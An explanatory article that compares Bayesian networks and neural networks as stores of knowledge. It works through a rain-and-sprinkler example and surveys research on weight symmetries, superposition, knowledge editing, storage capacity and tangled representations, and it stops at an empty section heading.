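# Bayesian networks and neural networks as stores of knowledge, and the problem of translating one into the other

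## What a Bayesian network and a neural network are

A Bayesian network is a diagram with numbers that records uncertain knowledge about some subject. Each node stands for a named variable, such as whether it is raining, and each arrow shows that one variable depends directly on another. A neural network is a numerical function built from many simple units, which pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths. A training procedure adjusts these strengths, called weights, using examples.

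A Bayesian network and a neural network can hold knowledge of the same subject. In a Bayesian network, a reader can look up how often rain wets the pavement. A neural network holds its knowledge in the weights taken together, and a single weight need not match any fact a person would state. So people have looked for ways to translate a trained neural network into something they can read and check, or to translate knowledge they already have into a neural network. The readable form can be a Bayesian network, a set of rules, a decision tree or an ordinary program. Each of these is an explicit model, meaning one whose parts a person can state and inspect one at a time.

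### Bayesian networks

Formally, a Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles: no path of arrows leads from a node back to itself. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a parent of B. Every node carries a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of the node's values for each setting of its parents. A node without parents has a plain probability. Multiply one entry from each table and the result is the probability of a complete state of affairs:

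P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Mihaljević, Bielza and Larrañaga (2021), in *Bayesian networks for interpretable machine learning and optimization*, derive this formula from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any variables: P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on. The variables are ordered so that parents come before their children. Missing arrows represent the assumption that each variable, given its parents, is independent of all other variables earlier in the order, so each variable's probability can be conditioned on its parents alone. A full table for thirty yes-or-no variables needs 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, over a billion, while thirty conditional tables with at most two parents each need at most 120.

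The usual teaching example comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist most closely associated with these networks. In *Bayesian Networks* (2011), an encyclopedia entry he wrote in 1997, Pearl draws arrows from the season to rain and to a sprinkler, from rain and the sprinkler to the wetness of a pavement, and from wetness to slipperiness. A smaller version, with invented numbers, keeps only the rain, the sprinkler and the pavement. Rain has probability 0.2, the sprinkler is on with probability 0.3, neither depends on the other, and an arrow runs from each to the wet pavement. The third column below is the conditional probability table for the pavement. The fourth multiplies the three relevant entries to give the probability that the case in that row occurs and the pavement is wet.

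| Rain | Sprinkler | P(wet, given this row) | P(this row and wet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.99 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.0594 |
| yes | off | 0.90 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.1260 |
| no | on | 0.80 | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.1920 |
| no | off | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0280 |

Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. Suppose an observer sees that the pavement is wet. The last column adds up to 0.4054, and the two rows with rain contribute 0.1854 of it, so P(rain | wet) = 0.1854 / 0.4054 = 0.457. If the observer then notices that the sprinkler is on, only the first and third rows remain possible, and P(rain | wet, sprinkler on) = 0.0594 / 0.2514 = 0.236.

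Rain and the sprinkler are independent, but once the pavement is known to be wet, learning that the sprinkler is on makes rain less likely. The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. Before anyone looks outside, the odds on rain are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. For an observer who knows nothing about the sprinkler, a wet pavement is 3.37 times as probable with rain as without it (0.927 against 0.275), so seeing one raises the odds to 0.84. If the sprinkler is known to be on, the pavement would probably be wet anyway (0.99 with rain, 0.80 without), so seeing it wet multiplies the odds by only 1.24, to 0.31. If it is known to be off, the factor is 18 and the probability of rain rises to 0.818.

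This pattern is called explaining away. In a similar example in the online tutorial *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, the probability that the sprinkler was on, given wet grass, falls from 0.43 to 0.19 once the observer learns that it is raining. Pearl's 1985 conference paper *Bayesian Networks* gave the general rule that where two arrows meet head to head, the path between the causes stays blocked until someone observes the node where they meet or one of its descendants. In a pavement network with a slipperiness node, learning that a passer-by had slipped would therefore be enough to make rain and the sprinkler compete as explanations. In *Bayesian Networks*, a handbook article dated 2010 but written about a decade earlier, Pearl and Russell thought explaining away especially hard to model naturally in rule-based systems and neural networks. A rule such as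 "if the pavement is wet, suspect rain" fires whatever else is true, whereas in the Bayesian network the drop to 0.236 follows from probability tables that were not written to produce it.

The same six numbers support other queries, in any direction. The probability that the sprinkler is on is 0.620 given a wet pavement, and the probability that the pavement is wet is 0.838 given that the sprinkler is on. Another query is the most probable explanation, which is the most likely joint state of all the unobserved variables. For a wet pavement, it is the sprinkler alone, with probability 0.474. Mihaljević and colleagues show the same kind of reasoning on a small invented medical network, where learning that a patient has had a stroke raises the probability of paralysis from 11% to 75%.

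If the arrows run from causes to effects, a Bayesian network can also predict what an action will do. In his encyclopedia entry, Pearl models turning the sprinkler on by deleting the arrow from season to sprinkler, setting the sprinkler to on, and leaving every other table unchanged. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence of a dry season, but turning it on yourself is not. Pearl concludes from this that a Bayesian network is a model of the environment, whereas he regards rule-based systems and neural networks as models of a reasoning process.

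The sum needed to answer a query doubles in length with each additional unobserved yes-or-no variable. Exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so an algorithm with a guaranteed moderate running time on every network very probably does not exist. In practice, methods such as variable elimination (summing out one variable at a time, in a good order) use the missing arrows to shorten the calculation and can handle many real networks. Pearl adds that a user can estimate how much computation an exact method will need before running it, and can use random sampling instead when the estimate is too high.

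Bayesian networks are sometimes confused with Bayesian neural networks, which are neural networks with a probability distribution over each weight instead of one fixed value. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* traces the name "Bayesian network" to the use of Bayes' rule in inference and notes that it implies no commitment to Bayesian statistics.

### Neural networks

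The description of a neural network in Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, still holds for the basic kind. Units stand in layers, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. Each unit j takes the outputs yᵢ of the units that feed it, multiplies each by the weight wⱼᵢ of the connection, and adds them up:

xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ

It then passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, for instance yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A bias, which is a weight on an extra input that is always 1, shifts the point at which the unit turns on. The value yⱼ is the unit's activation, which changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed as the network runs.

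A single unit can compute the probability of rain from the state of the sprinkler, provided the unit is used only on days when the pavement is wet. Let its input s be 1 when the sprinkler is on and 0 when it is off. With a bias of 1.504 and a weight of −2.677, its output is 0.818 for s = 0 and 0.236 for s = 1, which are the correct probabilities of rain. The negative weight represents explaining away. It does not appear in any table of the Bayesian network, but is the logarithm of (0.99 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.90), which combines all four entries in the table for wetness.

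Training finds the weight from examples, without anyone needing to know that formula. Rumelhart and colleagues measured a network's total error as half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. They reduced it by gradient descent, computing how the error would change with a small change in each weight and moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small constant. Hidden units, those between input and output, make this difficult because the examples give no desired values for them. Back-propagation solves this with a backward pass, which starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer to get the derivative for every weight in the network.

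One of their demonstrations was a network that detects whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its middle. A weighted sum of the inputs alone cannot do this. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the network had learned a solution that uses just two hidden units. In each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancels to zero. A negative bias then keeps both hidden units off, and the output unit's positive bias turns it on. The weights on each side are in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical pattern can cancel. Each asymmetrical pattern turns on one of the two hidden units, which suppresses the output. A person can understand this solution, though doing so took some analysis even with so few weights.

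The language models behind today's chatbots are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of activations, which many layers then revise in turn. Within each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier positions to each position, in proportions the network computes for each text, and a small feedforward network then processes each position separately. The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes the standard training objective as next-token log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually follows. To produce text, a program samples a token from the model's predicted distribution, adds it to the sequence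 and runs the network again.

### A model and a fitted function

Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, distinguishes model-based from function-based approaches to AI, using the example of a balloon that lifts a lever as it inflates. With enough measurements, one can fit a function from the amount of air to the height of the lever. That function is enough for some purposes, but it doesn't describe the mechanism, so it doesn't help predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon.

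The single unit for the pavement is a function in this sense. It has no output for the probability that the sprinkler is on, and nobody could work that out from its bias and weight, because many different settings of the six probabilities produce the same two values. If the climate changes and the probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a person can update the Bayesian network by changing one entry. P(rain | wet) then becomes 0.771, and every other answer adjusts too. To update the unit, a person would have to retrain it on new examples or know how its bias was derived.

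Both Bayesian networks and neural networks can learn from data. An expert can write the probability tables of a Bayesian network, but a program can also estimate them from data, and Pearl and Russell compare one way of doing so to adjusting the weights in a neural network. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) instead distinguishes learners, which produce behaviour or functions from experience, from solvers, which compute an answer from a well-defined model. He compares learners to fast, opaque intuition and solvers to slow, transparent deliberation, and he wants AI to combine them.

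Language models do not fit neatly into this scheme, because a language model is a neural network that also formally defines a joint distribution. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) describes how such a model factorises the probability of a text into next-token conditionals. This is the full chain rule, so in the terms of a Bayesian network, every token has all the earlier tokens as its parents. No table could list every combination of earlier tokens, so the neural network computes each row as needed.

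Autoregressive language models limit which queries are practical. For example, finding the probability that an unfinished sentence will end with a certain word requires summing over exponentially many continuations. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) points out that the shortcuts that work in sparse graphs fail for such models, because the network's state depends on the entire history, and that conditional queries on them are NP-hard in general. Inference in Bayesian networks is also NP-hard in general, but algorithms can exploit the missing arrows in a sparse network. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe next-token training as limiting tractable access to the model's knowledge to sampling from start to end. They fine-tuned language models to sample from the harder conditional distributions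 directly.

Hidden Markov models, a simple kind of Bayesian network for sequences, can answer these queries exactly, but they may represent the text poorly. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* reports that replacing "coach" with "employee" earlier in a text hardly changed such a model's prediction of the next token.

A language model can give sensible replies to different questions about sprinklers, which makes it far more flexible than the functions Darwiche had in mind. But it produces each reply by predicting one token after another, and training it to minimize log loss does not guarantee that the probabilities in one reply will be consistent with those in another, as they must be when a Bayesian network computes every answer from the same tables.

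### How learned networks came to dominate

Both lines of work took shape in the same years. Pearl dates the first Bayesian networks to the late 1970s, when they were meant to model how readers combine expectations about meaning with visual evidence. His 1985 paper proposed them as a way to meet the goals of the connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple units. Each node would act as a small processor and exchange messages with its neighbours until their beliefs stopped changing. Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) brought together the theory and the algorithms. Charniak (1991) considered it the best summary of the method but added that many people had contributed to the ideas. Many early applications were medical expert systems, and Mihaljević and colleagues recall that doctors were unlikely to follow a system's advice unless they understood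 how it had reached its conclusion.

Most connectionists were less concerned with naming each unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted a local representation, with one unit per entity, with a distributed one, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity and each unit takes part in many patterns. They valued distributed representations because they generalise without an additional mechanism. When a network is trained on the fact that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes also affect similar patterns, such as the one for gorillas. However, because every connection helps to store many patterns, one cannot point to the place where a given item is stored.

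Rumelhart and colleagues showed this with two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. They trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts about who is whose aunt, father, niece and so on, and it then completed the other four correctly. One hidden unit came to separate the English from the Italians, and another came to encode a person's generation, although the input gave neither property. Hidden units in large networks are rarely this easy to label, partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

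Hinton and colleagues thought it more fruitful to see distributed patterns as a way of implementing explicit structures, such as semantic networks (diagrams of concepts and their relations), than as a rival to them. But they warned that higher-level descriptions might capture only the coarse features of what a neural network computes. That would be a problem for any attempt to translate a neural network exactly into an explicit model.

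Pearl wrote in 1997 that the strengths of neural networks lay in quickly adapting simple motor and visual functions. Their breakthrough did come in vision, when a neural network almost halved the error rate in object recognition in 2012. By 2015, when LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published *Deep learning*, networks trained by back-propagation had also brought large gains in speech recognition, drug discovery and genomics. To recognise a dog in a hat, a function such as a neural network can be fitted to labelled pictures, whereas a model-based system needs somebody to represent what dogs and hats are and how they produce an image.

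Darwiche offered three reasons for the change. First, more data, more computing power and better statistical techniques had made it easier to fit functions. Second, researchers had discovered that some tasks that seem to require reasoning can be done by functions simple enough to fit. Third, the standard of success had dropped. Early machine translation was judged against a perfect translation, whereas web users are content with the gist. The third reason is weaker now, because Darwiche wondered in 2017 whether such systems could pass a middle-school science test, and today's language models do so easily. The second is stronger, because fitted functions can now do a great deal of written reasoning. Explicit models fell out of use in these fields because nobody could write or learn them at the necessary scale. They are still easier to read and check, which is why a translation would be useful.

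### Three standards for a translation

A translation can succeed by one measure and fail by another. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which concerns AI systems as models of the human mind, uses the term weak equivalence for a match of inputs and outputs alone. It places most current systems at that level because their outputs resemble people's but their mechanisms differ. The distinction between matching outputs and matching mechanisms also applies when comparing a neural network with an explicit model, as does a further distinction about meaning.

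To behave the same, the two networks must return equal outputs for equal inputs. The pavement example has 27 queries, each for the probability of one variable given any observations, or none, of the other two. A neural network would have to return the Bayesian network's number for each query, such as 0.457 for rain given wet pavement and 0.236 for rain given wet pavement and the sprinkler on. A list of the 27 numbers would also meet this requirement.

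To perform the same computation, the neural network must also match the intermediate steps. The four products in the last column of the table would have to appear among the neural network's activations, and the output would have to depend on them as it does in the formula, so that changing one of them by hand would shift the answer by the right amount. However, a Bayesian network does not fix the steps, and message passing and variable elimination reach 0.457 through different ones. Anyone claiming that the computation is the same therefore has to name an algorithm along with the model.

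The two networks have the same meaning only if their parts refer to the things in the world that their labels name. The part of the neural network labeled "rain" must vary with rain, and not with dark clouds or the time of year, even on days unlike those in the training data. The probabilities don't determine what a label refers to, because renaming the sprinkler "street cleaner" throughout would leave every number unchanged. They don't always determine the direction of an arrow either. Pearl and Russell observe that a network with an arrow from smoke to fire can represent any joint distribution that a network with an arrow from fire to smoke can. Only the network with the arrow from fire to smoke correctly predicts that clearing the smoke will leave the fire burning.

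## Why a single weight does not stand for a single fact

The single unit for the pavement gives the probability of rain only on days when the pavement is wet. A network that also covers dry days needs two inputs: W, which is 1 if the pavement is wet and 0 if it is dry, and S, which is 1 if the sprinkler is on and 0 if it is off. It also needs a hidden unit, h = max(0, W + S − 1), which equals 1 when the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is on, and 0 otherwise. A unit that replaces negative sums with zero in this way is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output unit then computes the logarithm of the odds on rain:

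log-odds of rain = −3.638 + 5.142 W − 0.744 S − 1.933 h

For a wet pavement with the sprinkler off, this comes to 1.504. The logistic function turns 1.504 into 0.818, the same probability the Bayesian network gives. The results also match for the other three combinations.

It would be convenient if 5.142 stood for one fact, such as how strongly a wet pavement points to rain. But it is the logarithm of (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.10), so it depends on two rows of the table for wetness, and it applies only when the sprinkler is off. Now suppose that better drains reduce the probability that rain alone wets the pavement from 0.90 to 0.70. In the Bayesian network, one entry changes. In the neural network, all four numbers do:

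| P(wet, given rain and no sprinkler) | Bias | Weight on W | Weight on S | Weight on h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −3.638 | 5.142 | −0.744 | −1.933 |
| 0.70 | −2.539 | 3.792 | −1.843 | −0.583 |

Yet only two of the network's four answers change. With the sprinkler off, the probability of rain falls from 0.818 to 0.778 if the pavement is wet and rises from 0.026 to 0.073 if it is dry. With the sprinkler on, the drains make no difference. The weights on S and h change only because they must cancel the changes in the bias and the weight on W when the sprinkler is on.

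Working backwards from the weights to all the facts is impossible. The Bayesian network has six probabilities. One of them, the 0.3 for the sprinkler, affects none of the weights, because the input already gives the state of the sprinkler. The other five cannot be recovered from four numbers. For example, a second town might have rain with probability 0.1 and four entries for wetness, in the same order as before, of 0.925, 0.768, 0.332 and 0.019 instead of 0.99, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.05. Apart from rounding, its network would have the same weights as the first town's, so nobody could tell from the weights which town they describe.

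This trouble comes partly from the narrow task. A network that answered all 27 queries about the pavement would have to determine all six probabilities somehow, but its weights would still not be unique.

### Many sets of weights for one function

A hidden layer computes a sum over its units, Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and the bias of unit j, σ is the nonlinear function and aⱼ holds the outgoing weights. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so shuffling the units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged for every input. In the network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained to detect symmetry, swapping the two hidden units would change most of the weight table without changing any of the answers. A layer of 20 units can be ordered in 20! ways, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

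ReLU units can also be rescaled, because they satisfy σ(αz) = ασ(z) for every positive α. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out, when this property holds, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged. For example, the rain network would compute the same function if its hidden unit were max(0, 2W + 2S − 2) with an outgoing weight of −0.966. The logistic function lacks this property, but reordering units leaves the function unchanged in any network of this form.

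*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter space symmetry as a transformation φ such that networks with weights θ and φ(θ) compute the same function for every θ. Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attributes a significant part of the redundancy in neural networks to these symmetries. A conditional probability table has no comparable symmetries. The entry 0.90 belongs to the row "rain, no sprinkler", and swapping it with the entry below would give a different model of the pavement.

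Because of these symmetries, a weight's position and absolute size carry no information on their own. This is a fairly minor obstacle, though, since people could agree on a standard order and scale for the units. The standardised rain network would still have four numbers that each mix several probabilities.

### Several features in one unit

Single units can be hard to interpret, as single weights are, even though a larger network might seem to have room for one unit per concept. Researchers who looked inside trained networks found something closer to the distributed representations that Hinton and colleagues had described. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, which began with the hope that single units would be a network's natural parts. Many units turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently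 unrelated features. So did attention heads, the components that carry out a transformer's attention step. Whole layers don't work as parts either, since some representations seem to span several layers.

One proposed explanation is superposition. Suppose a layer has just two activations, which can be negative, and has to represent three features: whether a text is in French, whether it is about cooking and whether it contains computer code. Two activations define a plane, and the network can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

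- French: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.866)
- code: (−0.5, −0.866)

The network represents a text by adding the directions of the features present in it. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching entry in that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Features present | Activations | Read-out for French, cooking, code | After replacing negatives |
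|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and cooking | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but only at half strength when two occur together. When three occur together, they cancel out and none is recovered. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, about 1% of the texts with any feature have more than one. If each is present in half the texts, that share rises to more than half.

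The units are now polysemantic. The first has a nonzero activation for every feature, and the second responds to both cooking and code. The weights are no easier to interpret. To detect cooking, the next layer needs a weight of −0.5 from the first unit and 0.866 from the second, and neither weight represents cooking on its own. A layer with thousands of units can fit far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has units, so a network could store many more features than units, though the features would interfere slightly with one another.

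Sharkey and colleagues caution that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, and that superposition may be only a useful approximation of how networks store information. The idea has still shaped research, because it suggests looking for directions in a network's activations, whereas earlier work looked at individual units. The best-known tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations.

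### Locating and editing facts in language models

The many weights that store a fact might still sit together in one part of the network. In the early 2020s, several groups looked for such locations in language models, mainly in the feedforward network inside each layer. One interpretation treats this network as a memory of key–value pairs, with one pair for each hidden unit. In this view, the unit's incoming weights act as a key that matches certain inputs, such as text about the Space Needle. Its outgoing weights hold a value, which the unit adds to the activations when the key matches, and which might make "Seattle" more probable as the next word.

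*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that Meng and colleagues built on this reading. Researchers use one of them, causal tracing, to look for where information about a fact appears as the model runs. Given the start of a sentence about the city the Space Needle is in, the model answers "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activations at one position in a few adjacent layers, and records how much of the lost probability returns.

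The other method, ROME, rewrites a fact. It treats one weight matrix M in a feedforward network as a memory that returns the value Mk when given the key k. To make it return a new value v₂ for the same key, one can add a correction:

M′ = M + (v₂ − Mk)uᵀ

Here u is a list of numbers scaled so that uᵀk = 1, which guarantees M′k = v₂. For a key k′ belonging to another subject, the correction changes the output by (v₂ − Mk) times uᵀk′, so u should make uᵀk′ small. To do this, ROME chooses u using statistics from a large body of text. The correction generally changes every entry in the matrix, so rewriting one fact slightly changes millions of weights.

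Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly, and used ROME to edit various layers, replacing each fact with a falsehood. If a fact had one location, edits there should work best. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score on the edited prompt was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

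Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other localisation methods, editing methods, models and datasets, which suggests that the problem is not just that causal tracing is bad at finding facts. They found that tracing did correlate with editing success in one version of the task, where the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise, much as tracing itself does. Even there, the choice of layer was a far better predictor. Most likely, tracing does detect where information flows, but an edit can override a fact at many points along the way without removing it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights stored the fact.

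An edit may also correct a fact but fail to change what follows from it. Someone might want to update the rain network for the new drains, knowing only that the probability of rain, given a wet pavement and no sprinkler, should now be 0.778. Lowering the weight on W from 5.142 to 4.890 achieves this, so the edit would pass a test on that question alone. But the probability of rain given a dry pavement and no sprinkler stays at 0.026, when it should rise to 0.073. Given a wet pavement with the sprinkler on, it drops from 0.236 to 0.194, when it should not change.

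Researchers have long tested edited models on more than the target question. Hase and colleagues also describe a paraphrase score, which tests the same fact in other words, and a neighbourhood score, which tests whether facts about similar subjects stay the same. Neither score covers whether a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also changes its directions for visitors, as it should. Recent work addresses these wider side effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) addresses the effects of an edit on related facts, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) addresses the breakdown of models after repeated edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) lists several risks, including that models apply new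 knowledge too widely, give inconsistent answers when updates conflict, or hallucinate more. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) calls the success of model editing illusory.

### How much knowledge a weight holds

Nobody can point to the weight that holds a fact, but researchers can measure how much a network holds in total and divide by the number of weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with invented people. A program wrote short biographies from each person's randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Because these attributes were chosen at random, the amount of information in them is known exactly. A birth date, for example, is one of 67,200 possibilities and takes about 16 bits to specify, and the five attributes together take about 47. They trained language models of many sizes on the biographies and calculated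 from each model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored.

The models stored about 2 bits per weight, across a wide range of sizes and shapes, once they had seen each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. At that rate, one person's attributes take up the capacity of about 23 weights. With only 100 exposures, the models stored 1 bit per weight. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each after training did not reduce their capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless and the models saw each useful fact 100 times, their capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, though marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

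Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens instead of biographies. They measured memorisation by compression. If a string takes 1,000 bits to write down without the model and 400 with it, the model has memorised 600 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so all of the saving must come from memory. The researchers trained small transformers, with between 80,000 and 7 million weights, on more and more strings until the total memorised levelled off. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per weight for weights stored in 16 bits and 3.83 for weights stored in 32 bits, so doubling the precision added very little.

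*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, though they measure somewhat different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could also use to answer questions in a new form, whereas Morris and colleagues counted anything that made the training strings easier to reproduce. Neither figure covers general skills. A model that can multiply can work out 2¹⁰⁰ without storing it, and Morris and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude knowledge of that kind. When they used ordinary text instead, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then began to replace details of individual texts with reusable patterns.

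Both figures are averages over a whole network. An average of two bits per weight doesn't mean that each weight holds the answers to two yes-or-no questions, and we can't tell from an average of 47 bits per person which weights hold somebody's birthday.

### Whether training makes networks needlessly tangled

Superposition would explain the tangle as a useful way to fit many features into few units, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that much of it is a defect. They hypothesise that training a network by gradient descent towards a fixed objective tends to produce a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that several disconnected mechanisms represent one concept, as if a program had separate code for adding apples and adding bricks. "Entangled" means that mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with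 each other. They contrast this with a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent properties have separate ones. A Bayesian network with well-chosen variables comes close to this ideal, because it has only one table for the wet pavement and uses it for every query.

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. A network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so a researcher can also display any hidden unit as a picture by colouring each pixel according to the unit's activation there. One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked from a set of 15 and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind those images to produce the next set. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layers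 to draw the same skull, using gradient descent from random weights.

The two networks produce skulls that look identical. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some units correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. When Kumar and colleagues gradually changed single weights in the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. Changing single weights in the trained network only distorted the picture. A single weight can therefore control a feature that a person would name, but ordinary training on the same picture produced no such weight.

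To check whether the trained network is also orderly, but along directions that cut across its units, Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of units and changed the weights in random directions. They found the same contrast. A more serious limitation is that the network learned to draw only one skull, so training put little pressure on it to treat symmetry as a rule. The researchers suggest that training on many skulls might lead a network to a unified solution, but they did not run that experiment.

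Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They infer that it used different mechanisms for stationery and animals. It might equally have had one mechanism for addition that sometimes received garbled numbers, and three trials per question cannot distinguish these explanations. GPT-4 got both sums right, which they accept could mean either that the mechanisms had merged or that the separate ones had become good enough.

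Later work suggests that fracture depends on a network's architecture and training. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to the Picbreeder task when the network's depth and connection density fall within a narrow range. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), AI models took the place of Picbreeder's visitors. The skull network they bred was less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but it had no single weight that opened the skull's mouth or eyes.

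In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network alongside a second one that learned to compress its hidden activations, and penalised the first network for activations that compressed badly. Image networks trained this way had visibly more regular hidden units. They also tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97. With a standard penalty on large weights, a transformer can fit the training examples within 1,000 steps but need some 79,000 to solve problems it has not seen. Adding the compression penalty made the typical run about 12 times shorter, counting only the transformer's own steps.

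How a network organises its weights can also affect how much it forgets when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand to compute y = |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so that a single weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. They retrained it only on positive values of x, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps, 20 times. It stayed much more accurate on negative values than networks that had learned the function by gradient descent. The advantage disappeared when they retrained it on a sawtooth wave, which doesn't fit the built-in structure. Evolved image networks also forgot less than trained ones, but adding spare units made them forget more.

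Lehman and Stanley retrained the skull network to open the mouth, a change they knew a single weight could make. Gradient descent instead spread the change over other weights, and that weight was not among those that changed most. This suggests that a weight with a clear meaning may not keep that meaning through further training, though the experiment is small and Lehman and Stanley both helped propose the original hypothesis.

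A large body of evidence shows that language models represent many features as simple directions in their activations, which counts against the idea of general disorder. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark that found such directions for places and dates. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the features for which researchers have found a predictive direction. Pushing the activations along such a direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly, which is stronger evidence than prediction alone.

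*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* judges it almost certainly false that every feature in a transformer is a direction. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which refusal and truthfulness take up several dimensions instead of one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim that a feature is a direction is well defined only for a particular model, a place within it, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

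Directions in activation space also don't settle the dispute about fracture, because they describe what a network represents at some point in its run, whereas Kumar and colleagues are concerned with how the weights produce that representation. For example, Li and colleagues found that a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello encodes the state of the board in its activations. As Kumar and colleagues recount, later investigators found that the network updates the board with a large collection of narrow rules. One of them applies only when a player has just moved to square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. A person needs only one rule for capturing pieces anywhere on the board. A translation that reproduced the network's computation step by step would have to include all of its narrow rules, even though the translation's description of the board could be simple.

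## Building a neural network from a Bayesian network

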